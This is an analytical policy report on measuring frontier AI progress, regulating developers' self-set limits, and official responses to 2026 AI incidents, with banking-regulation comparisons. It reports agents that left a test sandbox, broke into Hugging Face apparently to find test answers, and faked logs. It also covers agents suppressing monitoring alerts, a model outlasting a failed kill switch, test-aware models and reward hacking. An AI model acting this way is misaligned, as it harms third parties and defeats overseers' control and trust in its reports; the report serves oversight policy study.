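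Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses of perplexity as an indicator. Developers use different test data, and perplexity does not directly measure any task people care about or capture progress made outside pretraining. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows what its minimum is. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in loss could mean a large gain in intelligence, so a limit set there would need to be very precise.

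Different companies' models can be compared by loss in special cases. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test data, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could do this because it had access to the data and splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. For other developers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. They would also need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

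### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it.

His first point is that pretraining loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the losses and capability scores from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 reported them. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

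| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so their losses can't be compared. But among OpenAI's models, any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o but gained only 10 points.

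Pachocki could reply that loss measures a model's potential. GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, and a limit that takes effect before anyone develops a model's potential is arguably safer. This is a fair defence of loss as an early warning, but it does not help an overseer who needs to know how dangerous today's models are. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss during those years would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

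Kaplan's second objection is that loss would be easy to game. A developer would want its model's loss to look worse than it really was, and could do this in several ways that don't harm the finished model. For example, developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to a model near the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. A developer could change how it does this so that the loss stayed above the limit, and make up the difference later. It could also train with a somewhat different objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Kaplan thinks developers might end up doing such things without meaning to cheat. A higher loss would cost the company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low one.

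He contrasts this with capability tests, where a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because capability scores depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model. Kaplan's own comparison used the best internal set-up for Claude but the public one for OpenAI's models. A developer that wanted a low score could test its model in a weaker set-up. Both kinds of gaming are still hypothetical, because nobody has yet imposed a binding limit on either measure.

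The third objection to a limit on pretraining is how developers would respond. Kaplan expects them to put smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points by any means. This would be target displacement across the whole industry, since developers would meet the limit while making their models less safe.

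Kaplan's evidence for this is preliminary. He gives misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four Claude models that went through later training at around the same time. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This fits his view that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align, but four models from one company can't establish it. He also acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, which might have improved its score.

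There is also an opposing risk that overseers will have less reasoning to read. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but argues that pretraining will also improve the models that monitor other models. Neither company has shown which risk is larger.

### What each company stands to gain

Both companies have an interest in which measure becomes standard. OpenAI's figures show its pretraining improving remarkably fast, and they come from its own private code, which few others can use. Anthropic prefers to include an index on which its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and OpenAI's best released model scores 176.4. Anthropic computes this index partly from internal tests, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as *Over eight months of progress in two* explains.

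Self-interest does not explain everything, though. A limit on Anthropic's index might well restrict Anthropic first, since it has an unreleased model that scores 186.3. Both companies also gave competitors useful information by publishing their figures.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. These come closer to the danger that worries both men, which is AI development running ahead of human control.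 But outsiders can't calculate these measurements, so their trustworthiness will depend on the people who check them.

### Test scores

An overseer who wants to include the effects of reinforcement learning has to test the finished model. One long-standing problem with such tests is contamination, where the test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the model's training data. The model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it can solve 60% of the others, it will score 68 instead of the 60 it would have scored without the leak.

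In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff explaining that if test data is too similar to training data, a change that merely helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter. They therefore prefer to test models on the company's internal code, which has never been on the internet. This protects against contamination, but outsiders can't check the result.

Contamination affects some models' scores much more than others. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote new school-level arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. So contamination has distorted some published scores, but it does not explain the progress of the best models.

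The effect of leaked test questions on safety depends on what the test measures. They make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, which leads to unnecessary caution, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. This contamination counts as gaming only if the developer does it on purpose, and a high score alone is not enough to establish that.

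The more pressing problem now is that the indicators are becoming obsolete. Developers used to argue that a model was safe by showing that it failed at tasks it would need to perform to be dangerous. This argument stops working when models pass the tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how researchers kept writing harder tests to estimate the upper limit of what models could do, but by early 2026 models were reaching the top scores on those too.

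The evaluator METR has struggled to get precise results from its best-known measure, which estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limits of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could complete some of the hardest tasks METR had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

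Combining many tests into one index helps, because the index can keep rising as new tests replace old ones. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A seven-point gain from 179 may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than one from 130. This criticism doesn't undermine Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, which only requires the index to rank the two models correctly. It is a bigger problem for claims that progress has doubled in speed, because they assume that a point represents the same improvement throughout the scale.

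Models also increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

The state laws rely on each developer to decide how to respond to its test results. The best-documented example of a developer changing such a decision is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards.

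By February 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching the policy's threshold for automating AI research. According to its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Later that month it published a third version of the policy, which replaced the promise to pause with weaker commitments and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

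Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Kaplan also argued that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

The point about testing is valid and describes obsolescence. The point about competitors is harder to accept as a reason for changing the policy, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The company did not hide the change or misreport a result, so this was not gaming. Still, it loosened its most important limit when keeping to it was becoming more likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

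SB 53 allows a large developer to materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General has no obvious way to penalise a company that rewrites a limit before breaking it.

Limits written in words also leave room for argument about whether a model has reached them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" of research. She based this on METR's investigation of the company and her own reading of the policy.

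Developers sometimes make their limits stricter. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. A delay like this is easier to verify than a promise about dangerous capabilities, because checking it requires only the date when training begins. The METR staff inside Anthropic can probably see that date, though the public can't.

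## Have warnings about AI developers been acted on?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. No one is known to have been injured, but the attack was a clear warning that worse could follow. California's Attorney General acted, but some of the other authorities that might have responded had no power to do so, and others had no right to be told. A less famous complaint from February looks most like a case of regulatory inaction.

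| Warning | What stood between it and action | Assessment in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, under SB 53 | The attack fell outside the act's definition of an incident | Mainly a fault in the law |
| Hugging Face attack, under older California law | Nothing; the Attorney General investigated and sued | Action taken, result unknown |
| Complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework | A power with no visible use | Possible inaction |
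| Agent incidents, in the EU | Enforcement powers began only on August 2 | Too early to judge |
| Agent incidents, in Washington | No general AI law; a voluntary code instead | Mostly a lack of power |
| Warnings from former staff | Few bodies with both the power and specific evidence | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | No public authority enforces it | Crossed; too early to judge the response |

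### Who knew what before the attack

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

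People at OpenAI had foreseen something like this attack. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. OpenAI also noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. It later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the events between June 26 and July 13. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, so their report cannot show whether managers ignored a warning.

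There is no public evidence that any regulator knew about the activity in May, so it would be unfair to blame regulators for not preventing the attack. By the end of September, officials knew much more. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed failures to contain their models. Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June, and OpenAI had reported incidents involving US federal agencies. On September 20 an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

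### An attack that nobody had to report to California

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, and the part about models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to provoke deception.

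Snow's reading is probably right but open to argument. The test measured hacking and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI, and faking logs looks a lot like deception, so the office could have asked OpenAI to explain why that branch did not apply. But the branch also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and METR and Redwood published their findings only in late August, after the hearing. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

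Officials learned of this incident despite the gap, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both went public and OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement. A more secretive company could have a similar incident and tell nobody. When KQED covered the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Google and Meta had also done so by September, so the July disclosures were a poor guide to which companies had the problem.

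This is misspecification, since nobody had to game the definition for it to fail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and urges California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The definition falls short of these aims because it excludes the best-known incident of the year.

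It is also hard to tell whether companies obey the rest of the act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state's yearly incident summaries may not help much, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the Office of Emergency Services from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

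Even OpenAI wants California to strengthen its AI safety law, SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. But the state would learn nothing from this monitoring unless legislators also widened the definition of a reportable incident. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend improvements to the state's AI safety laws within two months.

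State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California called its concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener may be right, but he was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can show that an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Newsom's veto denied the state new powers, which is different from a regulator not using the powers it has.

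### What the Attorney General did with older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month. He did not need an SB 53 report to investigate. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

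Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit relies on public nuisance law and a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it does not depend on the narrow definition in SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

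Whatever the court decides, he escalated from a public warning to a lawsuit in less than four months. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, by contrast, spent more than seven months drafting an agreement they never delivered.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court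 has tested either side's claims.

The suit may lead other developers' lawyers to conclude that it is safer to publish less. Part of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta can reduce that risk by pursuing companies that disclosed little, and he said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A wider duty to report would reduce the risk further, because companies could no longer gain by staying quiet.

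### A complaint with no public answer

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had taken effect about six weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

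SB 53 allows the Attorney General to penalise this kind of breach, which can be established without an injury or incident report by comparing what a company promised with what it did. Yet ten months later, the complaint had led to no publicly known finding.

Bonta's office may still have acted. It could have investigated in private and found that OpenAI had read its own framework reasonably, or the inquiry could still be going on. The complaint was also less prophetic than the July attack makes it look. It concerned a released model, while the attack came from other models in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, so enforcing the framework in February might not have prevented the attack. Still, asking OpenAI to explain itself would have taken little effort. If the office never asked, it failed to act on a warning it had the power to pursue. A short public statement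 that it had looked into the matter would resolve the question.

Anthropic reported a lapse of its own in August. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, from May 2025 to April 2026 some traffic from outside firms that collect human ratings of Anthropic's models bypassed the company's filters for dangerous biological requests. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed the exchanges, flagged 1,197 conversations, and found no clearly worrying use that had given anyone significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its risk estimate because a safeguard it had believed was working had been off for months. Four of those months fell after SB 53 took effect. Whether the lapse violated the act depends on what Anthropic had promised in the framework it published under that law.

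### The Commission's letters

The European Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, and a spokesman soon confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 companies and concerned both safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

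The Commission probably asked fewer companies about safety than that figure suggests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two separate sets of requests. The 30 or more companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, and the Commission asked them about those summaries and copyright. It sent the requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring to an unspecified number of developers, including some of the most advanced.

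The Commission at first declined to name any recipients, saying that these were simple requests for information and that talks with all the companies were continuing (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients. As of October 11, officials were still reviewing the replies and had announced no breach or penalty, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

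The requests have legal force, and a company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose, and that its spokesman has said it is high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. Officials also have to establish which duties apply to which model, since models on the market before August 2025 get a transition period.

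It is too early to call any of this inaction. The Commission took the first step quickly, and four months is a short time for a legal inquiry into several companies. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also handled the first steps well, then failed to make sure the bank fixed its problems. If the Commission is still exchanging letters about the summer of 2026 a year later, and has neither evaluated a model nor required a company to fix anything, its response will look similar.

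### Promises in Washington and London

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump told the United Nations in September that safety warnings were a "hoax", but he and the Speaker of the House called a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies on September 29. Afterwards Trump produced a document in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The document was apparently the accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

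The code may have done some good, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators access. But companies face no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so the code gave federal officials no new power to act on the next warning.

Prosecutors and Congress do have some general powers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, people would probably treat it as a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mainly targets people who break into computers intentionally, and it is unclear how it applies when no employee meant the software to break in. Criminal inquiries are usually confidential, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that prosecutors have done nothing. Congress could also demand documents. Mission Local reports that members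 have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

Even the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois AI acts turned to voluntary measures. On September 4, they asked developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with outside verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

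Voluntary arrangements can be weak, as in Britain, where the AI Security Institute tests models before release only if developers agree. In September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1, and the institute could not require it to. According to Fladgate, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. A parliamentary committee has called for a law to strengthen the institute's position.

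### Warnings from former staff

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI guarantees failures by fixing safety problems only once they appear, and that AI developers should learn from the redundancy and planning of nuclear engineering and aviation. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York's city council in October that companies were being "extremely reckless", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path.

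These warnings deserve attention because both men had seen the companies from inside. But the warnings are hard for a regulator to act on. Coxon described an unsolved scientific problem, and no official can order a company to solve it by a certain date. Robinson described a culture, but an investigator would need to know which test went ahead without which safeguard, who objected and what happened next. The city council that heard Coxon does not enforce frontier AI laws.

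New York Attorney General Letitia James has called for whistleblowers to come forward, which could bring in more specific information. Workers can send it confidentially through a secure portal, according to Mondaq. The EU has introduced a similar tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Outsiders cannot yet judge either one, because they cannot see the tips and James cannot yet enforce the RAISE Act. Both offices could allow a fair test by publishing, without identifying anyone, how many tips lead to an inquiry and how long that takes.

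Developers sometimes act on warnings voluntarily. On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was good at lying to users. The decision was costly, and no regulator had required it.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to reach it. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

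- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to using 81 times as much (9 × 9).

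Anthropic reworded this test in April and again in July. The July change addressed the possibility that AI was only making up for a slowdown. Suppose a capability score used to rise by 10 points a year, would now rise by only 5 without AI, and still rises by 10 with it. AI has doubled the rate, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress would not be speeding up. This distinction is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it also made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

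In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before being able to fully automate it. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up factor of less than two, though its private figures showed that this was a close call. According to Life.ru's *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that future models might soon approach the threshold, and admitted that it had not always noticed in time that its research was accelerating. METR published its own assessment three days later.

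Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the start of December, Anthropic had said in a newer filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected of its next models. So Mowshowitz's prediction has not come true in this case, despite the rewording in July.

The measurements alone could not have settled whether the speed-up had crossed the threshold, because METR's confidence interval for the speed-up on Anthropic's index included values on both sides of it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run explains part of the rise, and that without it the index shows a speed-up of only about 1.4.

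The wording also leaves room for doubt. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would be about 1.2 units a year. The actual rate is then twice the historical rate but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI, so a strict reader could say Anthropic had not yet observed the required doubling. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, which may be why the filing mentioned future models.

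Anthropic's admission is therefore better evidence than any of the estimates. The company saw all the data and had reasons to stay below its own threshold, although rapid progress also attracts investors.

#### What was supposed to follow

Crossing the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop. Its policy says that, regardless of what its competitors do, the company plans to pursue unusually ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and systematically assess its models' alignment. It also plans to publish its findings, subject to outside review. Most of these plans come from a public roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the roadmap's relevant goals. The policy itself says those goals are not hard commitments.

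The stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry. They include security that could withstand nearly all well-resourced attackers and controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither seems likely to apply, because OpenAI is close behind and several developers are struggling to contain their agents.

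Anthropic's explanation is still that nobody would gain if it paused alone and left less careful companies to set the pace. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances if that would make its models safer.

The firmest requirement is for outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a model above the threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk, at least one independent reviewer must receive an almost unredacted copy and publish an opinion. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

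So far, Anthropic has said it is evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold. On November 5, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, along with new security and safety measures. The company had also let METR staff work inside its offices and announced a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next frontier model. These are real steps, but Anthropic took or announced them before it was publicly known to have crossed the threshold, so they are not clearly a response to it. It is too early to say that the company has broken its word. That will be easier to judge in February, when readers can check whether the risk report has appeared, whether an outsider has reviewed it and which security goals Anthropic has met.

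No public authority is responsible for checking whether Anthropic follows its policy, which is voluntary. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so California's Attorney General could penalise the company for breaking a promise in the policy only if that framework also contained the promise. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, not Anthropic's policy. Securities regulators can punish a company for misleading investors about a threshold in such a policy, but they cannot make it carry out the safety measures that the threshold was supposed to trigger.

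## Which remedies have evidence behind them?

No law specified what had to happen once Anthropic crossed its own threshold. American banking law, by contrast, has required regulators since 1991 to intervene when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, falls below set levels. Congress added this requirement after regulators responded slowly and weakly to a wave of savings bank failures.

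### Triggers that oblige regulators to act

In *12 USC 1831o*, Congress ordered regulators to take "prompt corrective action" so that troubled banks cost the deposit insurance fund as little as possible in the long run. Regulators sort banks into five categories by capital. On one measure, capital divided by total assets, a bank at 5% or more can count as well capitalised, while a bank below 4% is undercapitalised and must adopt a plan to rebuild its capital. If a bank's tangible equity, the most solid part of its capital, falls to 2% of assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

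When the law requires officials to act, inaction is less tempting because people can hardly blame them for a false alarm. Regulators have said that such requirements help state officials close failing banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open.

The 2008 financial crisis was the system's first serious test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 569 banks fell below the thresholds between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. Only 30 of the 569 were still open and clearly healthy at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the system. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the system appeared to have reduced losses by one to three percentage points of a bank's assets, a difference small enough to be due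 to chance.

The main problem was that capital is a late signal. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and capital of $6 million, a ratio of 6%. Borrowers have stopped repaying $10 million of its loans, and the bank will recover only half. When it finally writes off $5 million, its capital drops to $1 million on assets of $95 million, or about 1%. That single accounting entry moves the bank from the top category to the bottom, and a plan to rebuild its capital is probably no longer realistic.

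Regulators usually knew about the trouble much earlier. They had put 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO examined on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median listed bank failed 631 days after being added. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the last few days before failure. A trigger can therefore overcome regulators' hesitation only once its indicator moves, and any fault in the indicator also affects the trigger.

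The comparison of losses may understate the system's benefits, however, because it covers only banks that failed. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) said that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. The comparison would omit any bank that survived because of this extra capital, even though its survival would count in the system's favour.

Adding earlier triggers is an obvious improvement. GAO built a statistical model that also used earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets, unstable funding and the concentration of lending. In early 2008, the model's average estimate of the risk of failure over the next year was about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the system, compared with 3% for healthy banks. But most banks with a worrying reading will survive. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised a bank's chance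 of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. An early trigger should therefore lead to something mild, such as an examination or a compulsory plan.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) strengthened the case for earlier triggers. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the main capital ratio of SVB's parent company was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had a ratio of 10%. GAO recommended that Congress consider triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk and poor management. It had recommended something similar to regulators in 2011, but they decided not to pursue it. FDIC officials objected that the warning signs of the last crisis might not appear before the next. Their worry is reasonable, and it applies even more strongly to AI, where indicators have become obsolete within a year or two.

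Regulators have also preferred to keep their discretion. Congress told the Federal Reserve in 2010 to write rules for early intervention at large banks. The Federal Reserve proposed some in 2012 but never finished them. Its examiners had ten factors to consider before escalating, but no guidance on how many open findings were too many. The Federal Reserve agreed in 2024 to adopt measurable criteria, but had not yet done so when GAO reported on it that November.

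The FDIC has tried a different trigger, based on how long a problem has lasted. Since August 2023, if a bank has not fixed a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement or explain in writing why they think it unnecessary. Signature Bank left some findings about its cash planning open from 2018 until it failed in 2023. The new rule would have made examiners consider enforcement as early as 2019, whereas the FDIC acted the day before the bank failed. GAO cautions that examiners might still have decided against enforcement, and the FDIC said it planned to make escalation the expected course.

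This seems the most promising kind of trigger for AI. A rule could require the regulator to escalate whenever a developer leaves an auditor's finding unresolved for 90 days, and nobody would have to guess which test score will matter in 2028. But an official who wanted to avoid a confrontation could close findings too early or not issue them at all.

### What inspectors know that a rule does not

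One possible remedy for officials who hesitate or play favourites is to remove their choice of whom to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this with an Indian environmental regulator in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

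Random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator chose. The regulator concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of the plants got less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

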